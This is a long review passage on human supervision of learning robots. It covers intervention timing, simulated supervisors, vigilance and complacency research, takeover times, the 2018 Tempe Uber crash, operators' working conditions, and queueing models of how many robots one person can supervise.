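The comparison between groups is also less certain than its p-values indicate, because there were few experts and the analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each participant made four of them. The limit of one intervention also makes an early mistake more serious than it would be in practice, where a supervisor could place a second waypoint. Every scenario contained a failure, so the study cannot show how often people overlook a problem during a long run in which little goes wrong.

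New supervisors may do better with a limited role. *I call shotgun!*, an older study of more than 100 novices using a search robot, found that performance was best when the robot drove and the person gave it only occasional directions. On the peg bench, a new supervisor could start by judging success and resetting the board, then make corrections only after practising on deliberately jammed pegs.

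### Skilled operators compared with full autonomy

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, measured what skilled operators add to robots that can already work alone. Their 16 search missions were four earlier runs in caves and twelve controlled 30-minute missions. In the controlled missions, three or four ground robots searched an outdoor course for 16 objects such as ropes and helmets. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, took turns. The operator could steer or redirect the robots in half the missions and could only confirm the objects the robots reported in the other half.

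The teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects, while the robots alone found 81, which appears to include two confirmed after time had run out. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which the operator's team found 14 objects and the robots alone found 7. An added obstacle had left a narrow gap, and the robots had trouble getting through it without help. In another pair, both teams found all 16 objects, and the robots alone finished four minutes sooner.

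The operators helped most when the robots met an unusual obstacle. They needed to steer them directly for only about two minutes per mission, and spent much more time setting priorities for where the robots should search.

Directing the robots may also have taken attention away from checking their reports. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they could intervene, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. But every operator did the mission that allowed intervention first, so they may have been faster in the second because they already knew the course.

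After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators had lost confidence in the robots and taken over by hand, which made the robots roll over and damaged the hardware. A takeover can thus cause the accident it was meant to prevent, especially if the person is worse than the robot at that manoeuvre.

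### A supervisor's private idea of what is safe

Some false alarms happen because the supervisor underestimates what the robot can do. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) tried to use the points at which each person intervened to infer what that person considered safe.

The simulated vehicles moved at a constant speed of 3 units per second and could turn at up to 1 radian per second, so their tightest turn had a radius of 3 units. A vehicle's safe set contains every position and heading from which it can still avoid an obstacle. A person who thinks the vehicle can turn at only 0.75 radians per second assumes a minimum turning radius of 4 units, and so will expect it to start turning sooner.

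The group estimated each person's belief as follows:

1. The person drives the vehicle for a minute to get a feel for it.
2. The person watches it head towards obstacles and intervenes where a crash seems close.
3. For each of several possible turning rates, the software calculates how safe the vehicle would have been at each of those points.
4. The software picks the turning rate for which these safety values vary least. This assumes that the person always steps in at about the same perceived level of danger.

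In 397 of the 440 recorded interventions, or 90 per cent, the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle by itself. In the other 43, steering could no longer have helped, according to the calculation.

The participants then supervised teams of vehicles that each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an obstacle. They had to remove any obstacle that a vehicle failed to detect, which they could judge only from how the vehicle moved. Participants made an average of 12.5 unnecessary removals per trial when the vehicles turned at the last safe moment, and 7.3 when the vehicles turned at the edge of the participant's inferred safe set. When the vehicles treated every obstacle as twice its real size, the average was 4.7. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of the inferred set on trust.

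A wider margin therefore seems worth trying before a model of each supervisor. On the peg bench, for example, the arm could slow down well before it reaches the camera stand. The margin can't include the board, because the task requires contact with it.

### Why simulated supervisors can mislead

Training with real people is slow, so researchers often test new algorithms with a program that simulates the supervisor. The program needs a rule for when to intervene and a policy for what to do next, and the choice of either can favour one algorithm over another.

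Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, use a rule based only on the current situation. The probability of an intervention is

Φ(Q(s, a_human) − expected Q(s, a_robot) − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c represents the effort of intervening. The robot's value is an expectation because the person has to guess what it will do next. Suppose that c is 1 and the robot is reaching quickly towards a jar. If the jar is glass and the person's action would be better by 1.5, the probability is 69 per cent. If it is plastic and the advantage is only 0.2, the probability is 21 per cent.

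In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, this rule predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or always guessing that nobody would intervene. But Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it leaves out how people wait before taking over, for instance to see whether the robot fails in a recoverable way. In their comparisons in simulation, the simulated supervisor followed the same rule that their learning method assumes, which probably gave that method an advantage.

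Teegavarapu and colleagues instead based their simulated supervisor on recent progress. It intervenes with a probability of about 0.6 when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 over the last nine steps, and with a different fixed probability otherwise. They describe this as detecting stalled progress, but the fitted rule describes setbacks better than stalls because it requires the value to fall. A fall from 0.80 to 0.64, for example, takes the robot from about 22 steps away from success to about 44.

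They tested the rule on human data that they had not used to fit it:

| Rule for predicting interventions | Predictions that were correct | Real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Robot's current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress is poor | 18% | 61% |

Recent progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong.

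The group then checked whether each simulated supervisor led to the same ranking of algorithms as real people did. The human ranking came from the trials with four people mentioned earlier, which covered six algorithms in 48 runs. The group ranked the algorithms by final success and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and n is the number of algorithms. The progress rule gave exactly the same ranking as real people, so ρ was 1. The other two simulated supervisors agreed less well. Random interventions made HIL-SERL look better, while the rule that reacts to single poor actions favoured HG-DAgger. A group that tested only with the latter could have chosen HG-DAgger for reasons that do not apply to human supervisors.

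A perfect correlation across six algorithms is weaker evidence than it sounds. Swapping two adjacent algorithms in one ranking would lower ρ to 0.94, and this could easily happen with HIL-SERL and RLIF, since neither learned the tasks with real people. The correlation also depends only on the order of the algorithms, so the success rates could still differ widely.

The simulated corrections are also only a rough substitute for human ones. They come from a partly trained policy that succeeds 50 to 70 per cent of the time, so they are imperfect, but the policy doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as a person, who may hesitate, push the SpaceMouse the wrong way or change their mind about how to grasp the object. Researchers can use simulated corrections to rule out weak algorithms, but should have several human supervisors test the remaining ones.

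### Helping with the task and preventing harm

These studies mostly measure whether people help the robot do its task. Preventing harm depends on how often a supervisor misses an unexpected danger and whether they stop the robot in time. In most of the experiments, a miss could not hurt anyone or break anything.

| Study | Supervisors | What a miss could cost | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
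| Teegavarapu and colleagues, timing study | 8 | Simulated training time | None needed |
| Jiang and colleagues | 27 | Unexplored tunnel in a simulation | None needed |
| McPherson and colleagues | 12 | Points in a game | None needed |
| Robinson and colleagues | 2 | Missed objects, or damage to real robots | A safety observer for each robot |

The search missions with real robots come closest to measuring harm prevention. Robinson and colleagues counted two safety events with an active operator (one per 563 minutes of robot time) and three without (one per 371 minutes), too few to show a difference. Safety observers with emergency stops also walked behind the robots in both conditions. One of the two events with an active operator was a robot falling into a ditch, so the observers were still needed even with a skilled person at the controls.

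McPherson and colleagues' method can't measure misses either, because it assumes that supervisors always intervene while the robot is still safe. They also excluded participants whose inferred safe sets were less cautious than the true one, and these may have been the people most likely to intervene too late.

Waiting before intervening can help with a task, but it can be dangerous when harm is possible. It makes sense to wait ten seconds for a stuck exploration robot to free itself, but not when an arm is moving towards someone's hand. A supervisor who waits for progress to stall may also miss the hazards that a stall alert misses, such as a peg moving smoothly towards a cable.

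The right moment to step in depends on the costs. If a stop always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

cost of an unnecessary stop / cost of the harm.

In McPherson and colleagues' game, participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, so they should have intervened only when a crash was more likely than not. On the peg bench, an unnecessary stop might waste 10 seconds and a broken gripper might waste an eight-hour day, so stopping the arm is worthwhile if the chance of breakage is above 1 in 2,880. Where someone could get hurt, the supervisor should stop the arm at any sign of danger.

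The supervisor at the peg bench therefore needs two rules. If the peg is stuck and nothing is bending, they can wait about a second before correcting it. If the arm heads towards anything other than the board, they should stop it immediately. The group should also count unnecessary corrections and unnecessary stops separately, because a supervisor who hears only that they intervene too often may start to hesitate even when a stop is needed.

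## Fatigue and lapses of attention

A long training run can fill a supervisor's working day, and if it goes well the robot needs less and less help. At the peg bench, the supervisor might intervene in every second attempt in the morning and in one in fifty by late afternoon. By then, both tiredness and having almost nothing to respond to could slow the supervisor's reactions.

No published study seems to track misses or response times over hours in people supervising a robot that is actually learning. Robot-learning papers usually assume that supervisors get tired. For example, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists cognitive fatigue and inconsistent response times among its reasons for automating interventions. Many experiments also involve too few people to reveal such effects. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with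 Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) used one supervisor per task and acknowledges that others might perform differently.

### What studies with robots have measured

The closest study, done at Yale, is *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people stood beside a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm towards the correct hole whenever they thought it would fail. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan. Without corrections, the plan would succeed in 75 per cent of the 64 placements for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half.

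People watching the better robot missed 2.8 per cent of its failures, compared with 11.3 per cent for the worse one. They also unnecessarily corrected 9.8 per cent of the placements that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 per cent for the worse robot. Wang and colleagues had expected trust in the better robot to cause more misses. They suggest that people judge a good robot strictly and are more lenient with a poor one.

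Misses were more common in the first half of the session than in the second, so practice seems to have outweighed any tiredness. But the session was short, and even the better robot failed in one placement out of four. The result can't show what happens when a robot fails once in 200 attempts and the supervisor has been watching for hours.

Missed failures also affect the training data if the software treats every uncorrected attempt as a good one. The worse robot had 48 planned failures, of which people missed about 5.4 on average, and 16 good placements, of which they left about 15.7 alone. About 26 per cent of its uncorrected placements were therefore failures, compared with 1 per cent for the better robot. The paper instead reports 4.1 and 7.1 per cent, which do not fit its own definition of the measure, and advises researchers to be more doubtful of uncorrected attempts when the robot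 is good. The counts above imply that uncorrected attempts are much less trustworthy when the robot is poor.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports tests by the robot maker AgiBot in which teleoperators worked for an average of 62 minutes before feeling discomfort with an ordinary screen, and 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. Each device was tested in nine sessions, but the headset average leaves out two that ended after 3 and 8 minutes. Including them lowers it to about 16 minutes. The tests measured discomfort, not attention, so they do not show whether operators start to miss things at that point.

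In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), participants rated the mental demand of remote operation about 15 per cent higher in their second session. The paper suggests that long use might cause fatigue. But this was the only significant result in 18 tests (three comparisons on each of six workload scales), and at the 5 per cent level, about one such result would be expected by chance.

Older studies of people training software agents found that trainers give less feedback over time. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply. Tiredness is one explanation, but people may also have less to say once the agent behaves well. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on the agent's earlier behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog whose first two episodes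 were bad, alright or good. They tended to praise its next behaviour if the earlier episodes had been bad, and to criticise it otherwise.

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), some participants teaching a robot to dance paid it less attention as the session went on. While the robot was showing what it had learned, one person took something out of a pocket and another fetched the instruction sheet from a desk. But a third watched more closely whenever the robot moved a limb that had gone wrong before.

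A fall in interventions can therefore mean either that the robot is improving or that the supervisor is losing attention, and the outcome of the attempts helps to distinguish the two. In *Mulligan* (2026), the share of time under human control generally fell from one round of training to the next, while the operator and robot together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts on three real tasks. If the operators had been overlooking more failures, the completion rate should have dropped. On the peg bench, fewer interventions together with more failed attempts would be a reason to give the supervisor a break.

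### Long watches and rare events

Research on attention over long periods began with radar operators in the Second World War. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank clock face. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then 26, 27 and 28 per cent in the next three. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

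*Underload on the Road*, an article about partly automated driving, reports that most of the decline in performance happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off for the next 30 to 90. The size of the decline varies considerably. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a 15 per cent fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Another review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, notes that some studies find no decline and that it may be clearer in a group average than in any one person, so a supervisor who feels alert after an hour may be right.

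People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent. The next table applies these miss rates to 1,000 attempts by a robot.

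| Attempts with a problem | Share of problems missed | Problems in 1,000 attempts | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

The supervisor gets worse at spotting each problem, but the number of missed problems still falls because the robot causes fewer. This is reassuring only if all types of problem become rarer together. Suppose jams on the peg bench nearly disappear, but the arm still swings towards the camera stand in one attempt in 500. If frequent jams had kept the supervisor alert, the chance of missing a swing could rise from 7 to 30 per cent. The bench would then have its highest success rate so far, but about four times as many unnoticed swings as at the start of training.

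*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) tested together the effects of how rare targets were and how long people had been watching. People watched dots approach an object in the middle of a screen. Each dot normally turned away just before reaching the object. If a dot of the relevant colour failed to turn, the watcher had to press a button before it hit the object.

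When half the relevant dots failed to turn, misses fell from 29 per cent in the first two minutes to about 17 per cent. When only 6 per cent failed to turn, misses rose from 40 per cent to as much as 76 per cent over about half an hour. Correct responses also became slower when failures were rare and faster when they were common. Each two-minute block contained only two targets when failures were rare, so the individual percentages are rough, but misses clearly moved in opposite directions in the two conditions. Doing the task for half an hour was evidently not enough to cause the decline, since people improved when they had to act often.

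This is probably good news for the current peg bench, because the supervisor has something to do after every attempt and so never watches a quiet scene for 15 minutes without a break. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also cautions that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and involve little work, which limits how far the findings apply elsewhere. Tired hands and hurried resets may be a larger risk at this bench than lapses of attention.

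Automating the reset makes the supervisor's job safer, but it also changes the job from active work to watching. Supervising a robot for an hour with scripted resets and a 98 per cent success rate is close to the conditions in which people are most likely to miss a failure.

### Relying on a robot that usually succeeds

People also look away because they have learned that they rarely need to look. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people who monitor automatic systems. It found that complacency, meaning too little checking of a system that usually works, appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

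In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. A learning robot's reliability also changes, but late in training it may succeed for an hour at a time, which looks much like constant reliability to the supervisor.

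Long waits also slow people down. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge each significant change it made to the flight settings. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and even the longest of these waits is short for someone supervising a well-trained robot. After longer waits, participants responded more slowly and their eyes explored the display less. Their eyes also explored it less as the session went on.

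*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) studied much longer waits. Participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and the second-best checked the screen periodically and did other things between checks.

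That strategy suits tasks where intervention can wait. Someone who glances at the peg bench every 20 seconds will find a stuck peg after only a few wasted attempts, but will usually be too late to stop an arm that can reach the camera stand in two seconds.

Supervisors may not notice that their checking has become superficial. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who reviewed programs written by an AI coding agent. The reviewers readily spotted faulty work when they saw an automatic check fail, but were often highly confident while missing defects that triggered no warning. Reviewing finished code is more like judging success on the peg bench than watching a moving arm. A supervisor who has just approved 80 good pegs may think one that stands a millimetre too high is seated. Showing the peg's measured depth would help more than asking the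 supervisor whether they are sure.

### How long it takes to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies of how quickly drivers took control from an automated car when they had to. The average time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or had been looking at something other than the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after a warning they could hear or feel, and if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

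The earlier stopping-distance example assumed a response in 0.7 seconds, which is near the fastest of these averages. If the response takes 2.72 seconds and the command and brake delays stay the same, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 73 cm before it stops, compared with 22 cm in the earlier example. To stop within 10 cm, it could move no faster than about 3.4 cm/s.

A driver taking over may have to put something down, find the pedals and work out what the traffic is doing, whereas the supervisor at the peg bench only has to grip a SpaceMouse or press a button. But most of the drivers received a warning, and the peg bench gives none. A group without its own measurements should probably allow two or three seconds for a supervisor who has been idle to take over.

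### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact.

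| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | The system first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | It switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discards her earlier movement at each change |
| 1.2 s before | It recognises that a collision is imminent, but delays its response for one second |
| 0.2 s before | It sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
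| 0.02 s before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

The system kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies in the meantime. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. Even a person who could respond in 0.7 seconds would have needed the alert half a second earlier.

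The operator looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also found that the company had contributed. Uber had originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to follow the system's display and record events. It removed the second person in the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, which left the remaining operator with both jobs and nobody beside her to notice that she was looking at a phone. Cameras inside the cars filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The Board listed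 poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

Much of this could happen on a training bench. A group makes the same tradeoff as Uber when it raises the force limit to prevent needless stops and relies on the supervisor to catch the cases where the arm should stop, or when it sends the second person home once the robot is working well.

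Public records from 2025 and 2026 show who was monitoring test vehicles from inside the car, but not how well they watched. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat, where they had no steering wheel or pedals. Companies must report certain crashes to the US road-safety regulator, and California has collected reports of when test drivers took over. These reports cover missed hazards that led to crashes and problems that someone caught, but they omit hazards that nobody noticed and that caused no harm, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

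### The working day of a robot operator

Recent journalism describes the conditions of this work, though mostly for people who record demonstrations. The coffee-pouring operator at Encord told the Los Angeles Times that the repetition can cause some discomfort and the movements become second nature after a while. His attempts are no longer useful as data if he makes more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds. Encord says its planned remote-takeover work, which would involve hundreds of operators, could later move to cheaper places abroad or in the American Midwest.

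TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("For 120 yuan a day, I work as a 'teacher' for robots"), published in October 2026, has accounts from five people in China. Only one spends most of her time operating real robots. Three record their own movements with cameras or hand-held grippers, and the fifth runs a team that mostly does the same.

A 22-year-old in Shanxi worked six days a week wearing a headset and a battery pack and holding a gripper in each hand. He earned 120 yuan for an eight-hour day shift, or 15 yuan an hour, and 135 yuan at night. His shoulders, wrists and neck ached by the end of the day. Many of his colleagues quit after two weeks, and he quit after a month. A worker in Chongqing left a similar job with heavy grippers after less than three weeks. A team leader said that some people can wear a headset all day while others can't bear an hour, and that several had left because of dizziness.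 Simpler recording work pays a similar rate. Viola Zhou of Rest of World interviewed a woman in Shandong who films herself doing housework for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour.

Breaks varied widely. The woman in Beijing who operates real robots works for 45 minutes and rests for 15, and may listen to music or talk to colleagues. A worker in Guangzhou used to rest every two hours because his equipment needed charging. After his employer supplied an external battery, he could work for more than four hours without stopping.

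High turnover means many operators are still beginners. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* followed six people whose output rose to 2–4.5 times its initial level over five to seven weeks, longer than some of the Chinese workers stayed. When an operator is improving this fast, fatigue may not cause a visible drop in output.

The robot can also learn an operator's bad habits. The Beijing operator sometimes accidentally closed the gripper on nothing, and later saw the trained robot's gripper twitch in the same way. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* found that policies trained on demonstrations with detours reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance. If a tired supervisor starts taking longer routes when correcting the robot, a policy that imitates the corrections may do the same.

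### What helps, and how good the evidence is

**Short watches and rotation.** Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest continued to perform about as well as in their first half hour. People who watched continuously for two hours missed about 24 per cent of signals on average, so alternating would avoid roughly a third of those misses. If most of the decline comes within 15 minutes, even shorter watches might be better, but each change of supervisor takes time, and the new supervisor needs to know what the robot has been doing. Changing over between attempts, with the robot's motion blocked, prevents each supervisor from assuming the other is watching while the robot moves. The 45-minute spells in Beijing may be reasonable for limiting arm fatigue, but they are probably too long for someone who only watches.

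Two studies sensibly added a second person for safety. The Yale study kept an experimenter behind a curtain with an emergency stop, and Robinson and colleagues had safety observers walk behind their search robots. Neither study measured how many misses the extra person prevented. Two people doing the same job may each rely on the other, and Parasuraman and Manzey report that teams, like individuals, can accept an automatic system's mistakes. It is therefore better to have the two people watch different things. One can steer and judge the peg while the other watches the whole arm and holds the stop button.

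**Planted events.** A group can add harmless faults so that supervisors keep expecting problems. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that most remedies for missing rare targets did little. However, people missed fewer rare targets after a short burst of searches with many targets and immediate feedback. The study used picture searches, so the effect on robot supervisors is unknown. The group can also use planted faults to measure how often supervisors miss problems. On the peg bench, the software could occasionally steer the arm slowly towards a foam block and tell the supervisor whether they stopped it in time. The group would have to leave these attempts out of the training data.

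The dot experiment suggests that frequent action keeps people attentive, but the research on complacency is a reason to avoid tasks that draw attention elsewhere. Recording how each peg met the rim is a suitable task because it keeps the supervisor's eyes on the robot, unlike answering messages between attempts.

After the Tempe crash, Uber returned to using two operators and added a system that detected inattention in real time. Ficarella and colleagues could predict response times from eye movements better than chance, which is encouraging but far from a dependable alarm. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues predicted some errors more than a second ahead, but they used brain recordings that require a laboratory scanner. A camera that detects when someone has looked away for two seconds is more practical, but it will miss a person who is facing the robot and thinking about something else.

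A run of 200 attempts on the peg bench takes about 50 minutes with manual resets. Two people could supervise for 25 minutes each, or one person could take a break halfway with the arm's motion blocked. Once a script does the resets, the group should shorten the supervision shifts, introduce a few deliberate faults and have the software stop the arm whenever the supervisor leaves the chair. It should also set speed and force limits that are safe when nobody is watching, because the supervisor will sometimes look away.

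## How many robots one supervisor can watch

Shorter watches and extra observers protect against lapses but require more people. Many groups try to save labour elsewhere by having one supervisor look after several robots and help each one only when it gets into trouble. The number of robots one supervisor can watch depends on how long a robot works without help, how long the help takes, and how long a robot can safely wait while the supervisor is busy with another.

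### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it as

fan-out = (U + H) / H,

where U is the time a robot works acceptably without attention and H is the time a person then spends helping it. A robot that works for 90 s and then needs 30 s of help takes up a quarter of the person's time, so its fan-out is 4.

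A high fan-out is not always good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens U, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done.

H includes the time the person takes to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what to do and give the command. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort of understanding each new situation to grow with the number of robots, and think it probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If this effort adds 10 s to each call in the example, fan-out falls from 4 to 3.25.

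Fan-out also depends on how far the supervisor trusts the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. For example, a supervisor who checks on each robot after 60 s, although it could have worked for 90 s, has a fan-out of 3. In the paper's user study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

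### When two robots need help at once

The formula also assumes that each robot calls for help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Four robots would then keep the supervisor constantly busy without ever having to wait. In practice, some calls overlap, and at other times no robot calls.

The machine-repair queue, a standard model of one mechanic who looks after several machines, takes this into account. Suppose the working and helping times vary randomly around averages of 90 s and 30 s, following exponential distributions, and the supervisor answers calls in order. With r = H/U = 1/3, start from S₀ = 1 and calculate

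Sₙ = 1 + n·r·Sₙ₋₁

for each added robot. With n robots, the supervisor is busy for a share 1 − 1/Sₙ of the time. S₄ is 4.85, so four robots keep the supervisor busy 79 per cent of the time.

A supervisor who is busy 79 per cent of the time with 30-second calls finishes one about every 38 s, so each of the four robots gets help about every 151 s. In that time, a robot works for 90 s, receives help for 30 s and waits for the remaining 31 s, on average.

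| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait per call | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 s | 0.75 |
| 2 | 47% | 8 s | 1.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 18 s | 1.96 |
| 4 | 79% | 31 s | 2.38 |
| 5 | 89% | 49 s | 2.67 |
| 6 | 95% | 70 s | 2.84 |

The formula predicts that three of the four robots will be working at any moment, but the average is only 2.4 when robots have to queue for help. Adding a sixth robot raises the average by less than 0.2. However large the fleet, this supervisor can keep an average of at most three robots working, because a robot works for only 90 s after each 30 s of help.

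Some waits are much longer than the average. With four robots, about two in three calls come while the supervisor is busy, and about one in five goes unanswered for more than a minute. Robots that share a policy may fail at the same time, such as after a bad update or when the lighting changes, and the waits are then longer than the model predicts.

The average wait depends heavily on how long each call takes and how many calls there are. With four robots, it rises from 31 to 52 s if the supervisor needs an extra 10 s per call to understand the scene. If a more selective trigger, such as the alert policy of Jiang and colleagues, removed a third of the calls, the wait would instead fall to 22 s.

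A supervisor with one of these robots would be idle three-quarters of the time and may get bored, as people did in studies of multi-vehicle supervision. Two or three robots seem a reasonable load in this example.

### Robots that can wait

Every robot that shares a supervisor must be able to stop and wait safely, for minutes if necessary. An arm holding a pan over a hot plate can't wait safely, so it needs a way to put the pan down or turn off the heat before it calls the supervisor.

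A shared supervisor cannot be relied on to stop a harm that develops within seconds. The earlier stopping-distance example allowed the person 0.7 s to respond, but here a call waits 31 s on average. Giving urgent alarms priority would not solve this, because a supervisor who is freeing a jammed part on one bench would still have to look up, find the right robot and reach its stop button.

The queue also leaves out robots that are in trouble but don't call for help. With four robots, the supervisor is busy with one of them 79 per cent of the time and is unlikely to notice a problem with the others, so automatic limits matter even more than on a single bench.

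### Choosing which robot to help

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide a few supervisors among many robots that share one policy and learn from every correction. Their software assigns people as follows:

1. At each time step, it gives every robot a priority score.
2. A person who is resetting a robot finishes the reset, and a person who is steering one continues for a set minimum time.
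3. After that, the person stays if the robot still has high priority.
4. Each free person goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The group's own scoring method, C.U.R., gives top priority to robots that have failed and need a manual reset, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to robots that a critic predicts will fail. Early in training, however, failed robots score zero and stay idle so people can spend their time on corrections that improve the policy. Leaving them idle makes sense only if they do no harm where they are.

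They measured the result as return on human effort:

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + human time),

where M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is in hundreds of steps. If two people help four robots for 500 steps and the robots complete 60 tasks, the return is 0.5 × 60 / 6 = 5. Completing the same tasks with 250 steps of help would raise it to 8.6.

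The return can overstate how well a fleet performs when its robots rarely request help. When the group scored robots by uncertainty alone, the return on one task was high early on, although the robots had completed the task very few times. Damage lowers the return only by adding to the time people spend on resets and reducing the number of tasks the robots complete.

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, which were trained programs, not people. C.U.R. had the highest return on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the comparison methods. The researchers then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with resets but no corrections.

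| Task | Assignment during training | Tasks completed | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | Random | 746 | 340 |
| Two-legged walking | By uncertainty | 618 | 570 |
| Two-legged walking | C.U.R. | 771 | 289 |
| Four-legged walking | Random | 207 | 232 |
| Four-legged walking | By uncertainty | 257 | 109 |
| Four-legged walking | C.U.R. | 257 | 64 |
| Turning a cube in the hand | Random | 7,360 | 2,954 |
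| Turning a cube in the hand | By uncertainty | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| Turning a cube in the hand | C.U.R. | 6,033 | 2,344 |

When set to use about as much human time as C.U.R., random assignment did nearly as well on two-legged walking and produced a better policy for the cube. A group should therefore try a simple rule before building a more elaborate one.

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors for the 100 robots from 1 to 50. Ten supervisors gave the best return on effort on both walking tasks. A single supervisor spent the whole run on resets, because the robots failed faster than one person could reset them. Each reset took five steps, so one person could do at most 2,000 resets in 10,000 steps.

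On real hardware, two people supervised four arms that pushed a cube to a target, steering the arms over the internet and resetting the cube by hand. C.U.R. beat the other methods on every measure, but only narrowly. Hoque and colleagues suggest that predicting failure from camera images is harder, and that a policy may be uncertain simply because people choose among several equally good pushes.

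The model also assumes that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. In the queue example, adding 10 s of switching time per call raised the average wait by two-thirds.

### Three to five robots per person

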